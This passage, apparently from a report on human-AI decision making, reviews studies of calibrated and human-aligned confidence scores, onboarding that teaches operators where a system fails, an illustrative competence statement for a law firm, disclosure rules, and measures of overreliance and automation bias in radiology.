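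Suppose a bank's AI system gives a 50% chance of fraud to each of 1,000 card payments made abroad and a 20% chance to each of 1,000 made at home, and both figures match the recorded fraud rates. An employee who knows the customers decides whether each payment looks suspicious before seeing the system's estimate.

| Payment | AI score | Looks suspicious to the employee | Doesn't look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
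| Abroad | 50% | 500 payments, 96% fraud | 500 payments, 4% fraud |
| At home | 20% | 200 payments, 60% fraud | 800 payments, 10% fraud |

If the employee knows that a customer is travelling, that is strong evidence that the customer's payment abroad is genuine. The employee has weaker evidence about a payment at home that they don't suspect only because nothing about it stands out. So among the payments that the employee doesn't suspect, those abroad are less likely to be fraud, even though the AI gives them higher scores.

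If phoning a customer takes 5 minutes and a missed fraud takes up 60, a call is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 8.3%. The employee should therefore phone about everything except the unsuspicious payments abroad, which would take 8,700 minutes for 1,500 calls and 20 missed frauds. But this means calling about unsuspicious payments scored 20% and ignoring those scored 50%, which an employee who takes a higher score as a stronger reason to phone would never do. That employee does best by ignoring both kinds, which takes 9,500 minutes.

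Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that even perfectly calibrated scores can put a rational person in this position. By rational they mean someone who never becomes less inclined to act when their own confidence or the system's rises. Such a person can make the best decisions if the scores are also aligned with their own confidence, meaning that the true chance of the event never falls when either the system's confidence or the person's rises.

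A developer can achieve this by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the operator's confidence, which applies the multicalibration described in section 4. The bank's employee would first record a view of the payment, and the system would then show 4%, 10%, 60% or 96%. But the employee would have to do this for every payment, and the developer would need enough past cases at each level of confidence.

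Even when the operator and the AI system both give calibrated confidence figures, no simple rule for combining them is always safe. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and others that any non-trivial fixed rule for combining calibrated sources will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate source.

Some evidence suggests that alignment matters in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed about 15,000 judgements in which people dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm or guessed incomes with AI advice. The AI's confidence scores fitted people's own confidence best on the city task, which was also the only task on which people with advice outperformed the AI alone. But the tasks differ in many other ways that could also explain this result.

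They then ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. After seeing an AI system's estimate, they could change their guess. The estimates were perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, of about 100 players each. The researchers varied how well the estimates fitted players' own confidence by biasing which cards the players saw.

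When players' first guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. Some of that gap probably arose because the biased cards in the worst-aligned group tended to mislead players in the same direction as the AI's estimate, so the estimate corrected them less often.

A fourth group provides a better test of what a developer could do. Its players saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had used data from 302 other people to adjust the AI's estimates to fit players' confidence. This improved players' final guesses by only about 2 points. The adjustment had removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a better adjustment might improve guesses more.

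### Learning what a score means

Alignment should also make it easier to learn how to use a score. Suppose an operator's own confidence has four levels and the system's has ten. With alignment, the operator only needs to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, such as "when I'm doubtful, accept anything above 70%". Otherwise, they may have to learn separately what to do in each of the 40 combinations.

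Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, calculate how much this helps. They measure what a learner loses over *T* decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. If the person's confidence has *H* levels and the system's has *B*, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as √(*H* × *B* × *T*). With perfect alignment, a learner can keep the loss to about √(*H* × *T* × log *T*). This limit doesn't depend on *B*, so a developer can make the system's confidence scores finer without slowing the learning.

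The proof assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, even after rejecting the advice. Weather forecasters get this feedback, but many operators of AI systems don't. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested the idea on data from earlier experiments. It held up under imperfect alignment, but the learner was an algorithm. It is still unknown whether people learn faster from aligned scores.

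### Exaggerating on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, a developer could compensate by overstating the system's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on the same four kinds of task. They collected thousands of responses to advice and found that people changed their answer, or how sure they were of it, only about half the time. They used these data to build a model of how people respond, then used the model to find how to distort the stated confidence so that people's final answers should be most accurate. The distortion raised the stated confidence without changing which answer the system recommended.

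In the new experiments, people who saw the exaggerated scores improved more on nearly all the tasks than those who saw the originals. Among British participants, the exaggeration added 8.5 percentage points to final accuracy on the paintings but only 1.7 on the cities.

Exaggerating the AI system's confidence can mislead operators, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge, and they say that their method isn't suitable for practical use. The method also corrects only undertrust. The advice was right on about 90 per cent of the paintings, while people alone were right on 64 per cent, so almost anything that made people accept it more often would have helped. In the researchers' own simulations, less accurate advice produced smaller gains. Exaggerated confidence would worsen overtrust in an operator who already accepts too much advice, and Fregosi and colleagues warn that it could strengthen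 automation bias where mistakes have serious consequences.

Exaggerating confidence also takes a decision away from the operator. Someone who checks any answer with more than a 10% chance of error would check one marked 80% but skip it if the score were exaggerated to 95%. Exaggeration may also not work for long. Participants never found out which answers were right, so they could not discover the exaggeration. An operator who did discover it would probably start discounting the scores, as users of severe weather forecasts already do when they suspect the forecaster of overstating the risk.

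### Percentages and frequencies

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether the format of a score matters. They asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous, before and after seeing an AI system's answer. People were right 53 per cent of the time before seeing the answer and 67 per cent after. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time (12 of the 15 images).

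One group saw no confidence score, a second saw the model's raw percentage, a third saw a calibrated percentage and a fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency. Only people in the frequency group were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the model was more confident. Calibrating the percentage made no clear difference, but it changed the scores by only about 8 points on average, a change people may not have noticed.

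The frequency format may have worked for a reason unrelated to frequencies. When the AI's confidence was 72%, people read that it would call 72 out of 100 similar lesions benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The second number is roughly the confidence multiplied by itself, so it falls faster than the confidence. A confidence of 95% would give 90, and a confidence of 60% would give 36. This makes a doubtful answer look much more doubtful than a percentage would. As section 5 described, weather researchers have found no consistent advantage for frequencies over percentages.

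No format stopped people from accepting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer in 8 of 18 cases without a score, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage and 12 of 21 with the frequency. These numbers are too small to rank the formats. Some of the errors came with high scores, so people couldn't have spotted them from the score. The AI misclassified one lesion with a raw confidence of 94 per cent, although 86 per cent of the participants had judged it correctly by themselves.

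### What readers infer from the text

Many operators see no score and have to judge a language model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information this loses. They showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared how well these estimates and the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers' estimates about 0.6.

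Readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged the answers no better than others did.

The researchers then had the models open their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", which readers understood. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The models are several generations old, but developers could match wording to confidence in newer ones too.

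Better estimates did not lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer themselves. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions.

### Why frost probabilities helped more

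In the road-salting experiments, students who saw a probability of frost generally made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature. AI confidence scores have helped less consistently, partly because the tasks require people to do different things.

The students had no forecast of their own and only had to decide what to do about, say, a 20 per cent chance of frost. In most of the AI experiments, people had already reached their own answer and had to weigh it against the system's, as professional forecasters do with guidance.

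The students could also act on a worrying number by salting the road, whereas someone who doubts an AI system's answer to a puzzle with eight options still has to find the right one. The students learned each night's result too, while Vodrahalli and colleagues and Cao and colleagues gave participants no feedback on their answers.

The probabilities also differed in quality. The frost probabilities were informative, at least for the students who benefited from them, but ChatGPT-5's probabilities on the LSAT questions were often high when it was wrong.

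None of these AI experiments let people spend time checking a doubtful output, as an operator often would. With that option, the decision would be much more like deciding whether to salt a road. The operator would only need to know the chance of error well enough to decide whether a five-minute check was worthwhile, and wouldn't need a better answer in advance. A score with good resolution could then help even an operator who knows less about the subject than the system does.

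## Telling operators where the system is strong and weak

A confidence score describes one output. A developer can also tell operators which kinds of cases the system handles well or badly, either before they start or as they work. How much this helps depends partly on what operators would work out themselves.

### Learning from experience where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues use the term error boundary for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They used a game about inspecting objects on an assembly line to test how well people learn this boundary. An AI system called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Players who accepted its answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned them nothing. Players couldn't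 judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object of one kind, such as small circles, and right about all the others. Players came closer to the best possible earnings as the game went on. One player lost money on a small red circle and began rejecting small red circles. The player then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

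Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object instead of one, and they generally earned less when the objects had more features. Learning was also harder when Marvin was sometimes right about the kind it tended to fail on, though players still improved if it was always right about everything else. When it was wrong on 85 per cent of that kind and 15 per cent of the rest, players barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in any round.

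The payments may explain part of that last result. If Marvin is right 85% of the time, players earn 1 cent on average by accepting its answer, so they lost little by never accepting. But real systems usually make some errors on every kind of case, so operators will probably find the boundary harder to learn than players did in the simpler versions. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, which makes learning look easier than it was.

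They recommend that developers consider how predictable a system's errors are, and sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy to make them more predictable. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research programme on explainable AI, describes another advantage of predictable errors. Researchers rigged an AI system in a combat game to stop attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this were better at choosing when to use the system, and could also move their own units to lure the enemy out of that corner. Similarly, an operator who knows that an assistant misreads scanned documents can convert them to text first.

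### Guessing from a few answers

People use language models for so many kinds of tasks that they often have to guess how well a model will do on one task from how it did on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law.

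For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, the inference was often reasonable but wrong. For example, people who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic. But Llama 2, a model of the time, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out where one football player ended up after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical question about a teammate.

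As a result, a more capable model can do worse on the work people give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has learned the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. If the user concludes that the second model can do all three and gives it equal amounts of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

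Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, using a small language model to predict what people would believe. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. With the second weighting, a model's score is roughly the average doubt people would have felt about the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392, so people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly, and the best model about 61 per cent. The difference is small, and all the models are now old. It matters more that people would have expected right answers to most of the questions that either model got wrong.

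### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what happens when people use one assistant for several tasks. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

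For every ten points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next. At that rate, someone who had come to expect 90 per cent would start the next task 18 points above someone who had come to expect 30 per cent. The researchers treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because a system that does one job well often does others well, and participants had no way of knowing that this one didn't. But the carry-over didn't help them here, because anyone who had just finished the assistant's best task could only move on to a worse one.

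Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, requires. They were also more likely to hand over a question when their estimate was higher. So an operator who starts using a trusted assistant for a new kind of work may rely on it too much at first and correct this slowly, even if, like these participants, they see the right answer every time. Telling operators the success rate for each kind of task at the start could spare them some of this slow learning.

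### Why one accuracy figure does little

Developers often publish a single accuracy figure. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how such a figure affects whether people follow a system's advice. Participants used advice from an AI system to predict whether someone would want a second date. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the results. People who didn't know the system's accuracy agreed with it in about 75 per cent of their final decisions. A stated accuracy of 60 or 70 per cent made no difference, and 90 or 95 per cent raised agreement only to about 80 per cent. The stated figure stopped having an effect once participants saw how the system had performed on their own cases.

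He and colleagues wondered whether people simply didn't understand the percentage. In two experiments, 281 and 248 people predicted the outcome of loans with a system that was 75 per cent accurate. Some saw an analogy that compared this figure with something more familiar. The analogies made the figure easier to understand and slightly raised trust, but didn't help people rely on the system in the right cases. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own ability. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation that includes these experiments, concludes that people can rely too much on an AI system when they misjudge its competence, and too little when they misjudge their own.

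If that is right, operators need to know their own success rate as well as the system's. Someone who is right 65% of the time but believes they are right 85% of the time will see no reason to follow a system that is right 75% of the time. But even an operator who knows both averages can't tell from them which answers to accept, as described in section 4.

A single figure is more useful for choosing between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants faced decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could make these themselves or give them to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they were better at avoiding the poor ones, but they didn't hand over more decisions. A group that could also see the quality of the data behind each system avoided the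 poor ones, but gave only about 58 per cent of its decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. It earned about 20 per cent less than it would have if it had handed over every decision.

### How IntegrAI finds and teaches regions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a more targeted method called IntegrAI. It searches for regions where operators would make fewer errors if they changed how they use the system, and then teaches those regions through onboarding, which is training before operators start. One of the tasks in their tests was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. For that task, the method worked as follows:

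1. Collect people's answers. Twenty-five people judged photographs without the AI system and then with it. The researchers recorded their answers and whether they pressed a button to use the AI's answer. This covered 400 photographs, and the researchers trained a model to estimate what people would have done with the rest.

2. Arrange the cases by similarity. Software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar photographs have similar numbers.

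3. Search for regions. A region is a cluster of similar cases in which the same advice, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would usually be right. The algorithm finds the region where that advice would prevent the most errors, compared with what people already do. It then repeats the search, taking into account the regions it has already found. For the traffic lights, it found ten.

4. Describe each region in words. A language model receives captions for 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, and writes a description that separates them. The algorithm then looks for the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and asks for a new description. In one example, the first description covered highways at night in any weather. The algorithm found a busy city street at night that also fitted, and after two rounds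 the description specified highways without much traffic.

5. Teach the regions. For each region, the operator judges an example with the AI's answer on the screen and learns whether each of them was right. The operator then sees the region's description, the advice, the accuracy of people and the AI there, and more examples. At the end, the operator repeats any lessons they got wrong.

Unlike a skill map, which covers every region, the third step selects only regions where users need to change what they do. Suppose that in 100 photographs of night-time highways, people judge 70 correctly and the AI judges 90 correctly. If people have been ignoring the AI there, advising them to use it would prevent 20 errors. The advice would prevent none if they already use it, so the algorithm would then search other regions.

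### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding on the traffic lights and on multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects. For the exam questions, GPT-3.5 supplied an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also tested recommendations, which appeared beside the AI's answer during the task and gave the advice and description for that region. These are the average scores:

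| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after onboarding | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding raised people's accuracy on the traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points, to 82.6 per cent. They also answered faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8, and used the AI's answer 25.5 per cent of the time instead of 16.5. The AI alone scored only 79 per cent, so using it more often at random cannot explain the whole gain. People must have become better at choosing when to use it, or at reading the photographs.

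It is less clear that the participants learned the regions. Another group practised with feedback but saw no descriptions, on examples from regions found by an older method. It scored 80.4 per cent, 2.2 points below the group that saw descriptions, and with about 50 people in each group, chance could easily explain that gap. Some of IntegrAI's descriptions were also too vague to help anyone recognise a region. One referred to "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph of a road. Practice with feedback may therefore have produced much of the gain.

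Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was already far more accurate than the people and its explanations sometimes showed uncertainty.

A third possible reason is that people in the comparison group already knew much of what onboarding taught. Before both tests, everyone read a card that gave the AI's accuracy by category. The card for the exam questions gave accuracy by subject, such as 86 per cent for psychology and sociology and 43 per cent for machine learning, and anyone can recognise a question's subject before answering it. The card for the traffic lights was less helpful. It gave 86 per cent for photographs without traffic lights and 62 per cent for those with one to four, but people who knew which photographs had traffic lights would not have needed the AI. Onboarding therefore had more to add in that test. Every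 group saw a card, so we can't tell from the tests how much the card itself helped.

The AI's 43% accuracy on machine learning questions is still higher than the 25% that someone would get by guessing among four options, so people who can only guess would do better to use its answers.

Recommendations without onboarding seemed to make people worse at the exam questions, though the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons). Accuracy was about five points lower than with no recommendations, and each question took about six seconds longer. People also used the AI's answer less often, 34 per cent of the time instead of 40, although the AI was much more accurate than they were.

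In an earlier study, Mozannar and other colleagues asked people to describe in their own words the regions where an AI system did well or badly. Only half described them accurately, and those people performed significantly better on the task. Knowing the regions may have helped them, or people who are good at spotting such patterns may also be better at the task. Because of this finding, the researchers had a language model write the descriptions. But a vague description may be no more useful to an operator than a wrong guess. A more direct test would be to give operators new cases after onboarding and ask which region each belongs to.

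### Notes beside difficult cases

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tried the simpler method of putting a short note, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", beside each case of a type the AI system often got wrong.

Their 225 participants each judged 30 cases in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, identifying birds or classifying satellite images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 95 per cent of 20 ordinary cases, 40 per cent of five difficult cases and 20 per cent of another five difficult cases. One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and notes on the ten difficult cases. The hotel review and bird figures in section 3 come from this experiment.

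On the hotel reviews and birds, people with the AI and the notes did significantly better than people working alone. They did not do significantly better overall than people who saw the AI without the notes, though each group had only about 25 people. On the satellite images, people working alone were correct about 90 per cent of the time, and neither the AI nor the notes made a significant difference.

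The notes clearly corrected overreliance in one case. The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker that people could tell apart. People who saw its answers without a note did worse on these birds than people working alone, and adding the note eliminated that gap.

The notes didn't significantly improve accuracy on the hotel reviews they described. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Anyone who reversed its answers on all ten difficult reviews and accepted the rest would have been right on 26 of 30, or 87%, but participants averaged 69%. Adding "so the opposite answer is usually right" to the note might have helped more than the percentage alone.

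Most of the gain on the reviews came from the ordinary ones, which had no notes. Cabrera and colleagues think people relied on the AI more when they saw no note. That was sensible here because the researchers had put notes on every type of review the AI handled badly. A real developer won't have found every weakness, so an operator could take a missing note as reassurance even though nobody has tested that kind of case.

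The notes made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

Cabrera and colleagues argue that operators may need to work around a weakness for some time even after the developer knows about it, because a fix can require expensive new data and can cause failures elsewhere. They recommend that descriptions tell operators what to do, stay short, and cover only failures that are common or serious.

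### A competence statement

Forecasting centres publish the number of forecasts behind each score, a baseline, and the period the scores cover. An organisation could do the same for an AI system on a single page. The example below covers the law firm in section 6 after its update. The figures for the lawyers and the last three rows are new, and all the figures are invented.

**Contract summaries: where the system can be relied on**

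- System: version 2, tested 2–20 November 2026. Do not use this page for any other version.
- A summary counts as right if a lawyer finds no false statement and no missing obligation.
- The test cases are past jobs from this firm. The developer did not use them to train the system.
- "Lawyers alone" shows how often our lawyers were right without the system, on 100 leases, 100 supply contracts and 50 shipping contracts.
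- The advice assumes that a check takes 5 minutes and a missed error costs 60.
- Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of contract | Cases | System right | Lawyers alone | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 400 | 97% (95–98) | 90% (83–94) | Accept |
| Lease | 400 | 88% (84–91) | 93% (86–97) | Check. Version 1 was better at these (95%) |
| Shipping | 200 | 85% (79–89) | 84% (71–92) | Check |
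| Licence | 12 | 75% (47–91) | Not measured | Check. Too few cases to judge |
| Employment | 0 | No evidence | Not measured | Check, and record the result |
| Any contract not in English | 0 | No evidence | Not measured | Check, and record the result |

Operators can recognise every region before they see a summary. The ranges show whether more testing could change the advice. The costs are the same as in the section 3 example, so lawyers should check a summary if its chance of error is above 8.3%. For supply contracts, the error rate is about 5% even at the top of the range, so lawyers can accept the summaries. For leases, it is about 9% even at the bottom of the range, so they should check. If a range included the threshold, the firm would need to test more cases or check as a precaution.

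The "Lawyers alone" column is there because operators may overestimate themselves. A lawyer who assumes they rarely make mistakes in supply contracts might otherwise keep rewriting summaries that are better than their own. A firm-wide average may not persuade them, so it would be better to give each lawyer their own figure if there are enough cases.

"No evidence" has to appear on the page because operators may take a missing entry as approval. It means that nobody has tested the system there, which is not what a blank area means on a seasonal forecaster's skill map. If the firm later tests the system on employment contracts and it does badly, the firm should record that result in the row.

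The firm could show the relevant row beside each summary so that lawyers don't have to remember the page. The display should include the accuracy figures as well as the advice. Students in the road-salting game in section 5 soon stopped following a bare recommendation, and Mozannar and colleagues' recommendations, which gave no accuracy figures, didn't reliably help.

The experiments don't show that a page like this would improve decisions. Mozannar and colleagues' card is the closest to it, but their experiment had no group without a card. The firm could find out by giving the page to half of its lawyers for a month, then comparing how many errors each group misses and how much time it spends on checks.

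### What disclosure rules can add

A firm that writes its own statement has strong reason to be honest, but a company selling an AI system has more reason to publish only its good results. The developer in this example could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy on supply contracts without mentioning leases.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as Erlei and colleagues describe it, requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That is useful to someone who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but an operator already knows this and needs to know where the system fails. Erlei and colleagues consider transparency standards under the Act fragmented and poorly grounded in evidence about how users behave.

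One study suggests that simple, enforceable rules may work better than detailed reports, but its experiment gives only limited support for this. People who saw only accuracy scores, in a market with few poor systems, did as well as people who also saw a second score, in a market with many. Because the two groups differed in both the market and the information they had, the comparison can't show that less information is better. People with only accuracy scores also became worse at using them as poor systems became more common, while people with both scores still avoided the poor systems when there were many.

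Disclosure rules in other industries have had mixed effects. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades improved practices at restaurants and drew customers to the better ones. Public report cards in health care also influenced patients' choices, but they led some providers to select lower-risk patients. An AI developer could similarly raise its published scores by testing on easier cases. A disclosure rule would therefore need to cover how developers choose test cases, and require them to list the kinds of work the system did badly or was never tested on.

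## Correcting undertrust and automation bias together

An operator who reads that a system does badly on leases may start checking only leases, or everything. Testing whether such advice helps requires counting both how often operators accept wrong output and how often they reject correct output. A remedy that only makes operators warier reduces the first error but increases the second, so it looks successful if a study counts only the first.

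### Counting each error separately

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer each question before and after seeing an AI system's answer. They left out the questions on which the person and the AI agreed at first, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway. Two kinds of disagreement remain:

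- The person is wrong and the AI is right. The undertrust rate is the share of these cases in which the person keeps the wrong answer.
- The person is right and the AI is wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the wrong answer.

In the experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI system that classified half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's answer, while the other also saw which words in the review had influenced it.

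| Shown to people | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 70% | 28% |
| AI's answer and influential words | 61% | 31% |

Showing the words reduced undertrust (*p* = 0.05) and made no significant difference to overreliance. People who saw only the answer (first column) mostly stuck to their first answer, switching 30 per cent of the time when the advice was right and 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong. These similar rates suggest that they hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 28 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

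### Willingness and discrimination

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition with two parts: people have to tell right advice from wrong, and then act on the difference. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this ability from a general willingness to accept advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use these formulas:

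*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of correct output that a person accepts, and *F* is the share of incorrect output they accept. *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, *d′*, is zero when a person accepts correct and incorrect output at the same rate. Bias, *c*, is negative for someone inclined to accept output and positive for someone inclined to reject it.

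Someone who accepts 84% of correct output and 16% of incorrect output has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0, while someone who accepts 84% of both has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −1. In the hotel review experiment, *d′* was only 0.04 for people who saw the AI's answer alone and 0.23 for those who also saw the words.

Peirce scored Finley's tornado forecasts in much the same way, by subtracting the false alarm rate from the share of tornadoes forecast. An operator who accepts an output is in effect forecasting that it is right. The advantage of *d′* over Peirce's score is that it stays the same when a person merely becomes more or less willing to accept outputs, provided the bell curves are a fair description.

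### What a general warning achieves

Section 4 described a system that is right 95% of the time in region A and 65% of the time in region B, and an operator who is right 80% of the time in both. The regions are equally common. Suppose the operator uses the system's answer in 70% of cases in each region and their own answer in the rest. A general warning then cuts this to 50%. The table compares these habits with two that treat the regions differently:

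| Use in A | Use in B | Right overall | Wrong output accepted | Right output rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 30% | 0 | −0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | 85.25% | 29% | 38% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 41% | 1.39 | 0.46 |

The warning makes the operator accept fewer wrong answers, but accuracy stays at 80% because the operator also rejects more right ones. If the operator uses the AI's answers 90% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, accuracy is ½ × (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%) + ½ × (0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 80%) = 85.25%.

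These figures assume that, within a region, the operator's decision to use the system's answer is unrelated to whether that answer, or the operator's own, is right. Operators would do better than this if they could spot some of the system's errors within a region, and worse if they found its wrong answers especially convincing.

The best policy in the table rejects 41% of the system's correct output, while using the system's answer in 70% of cases in both regions rejects only 30%. The extra rejections aren't undertrust, because the operator does better alone in region B and can't tell which of the system's answers there are correct. The table counts all output, whereas Schemmer and colleagues count only disagreements. In a study that reported only the share of correct output rejected, the best policy would rank third of the four.

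General warnings help when the system is less accurate than the operator on average. If it were right only 45% of the time in B, cutting use from 70% to 50% in both regions would raise overall accuracy from 73% to 75%, and stopping use altogether would raise it to 80%. If the system is more accurate on average, general encouragement helps. Neither approach comes close to the 87.5% accuracy that using the system only in A would still give.

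### Evidence of automation bias

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look, and showed them suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

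That is a large effect, but the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between aided and unaided reading, so the radiologists may have made some of the errors without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. The same radiologists also rejected good advice. When the suggestion was right, each group still chose a different rating about a fifth of the time.

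A 2026 study led by Yan Chen compared mammogram readings made with and without a commercial AI system, six weeks apart. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for ten readers. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. But on 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39 per cent instead of 21.

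Deference to the AI would explain the first result but not the second. Readers may have become less willing to raise an alarm in general, which would explain both. The AI also scored its marks, and a low score may have reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram, the AI scored its marks at 35 and 10 per cent. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on that mammogram without the AI, but only two did with it.

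False alarms did sway inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable when reading unaided, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases. Experience protected readers fully here and only partly in the mammography experiment, but this study had just nine readers.

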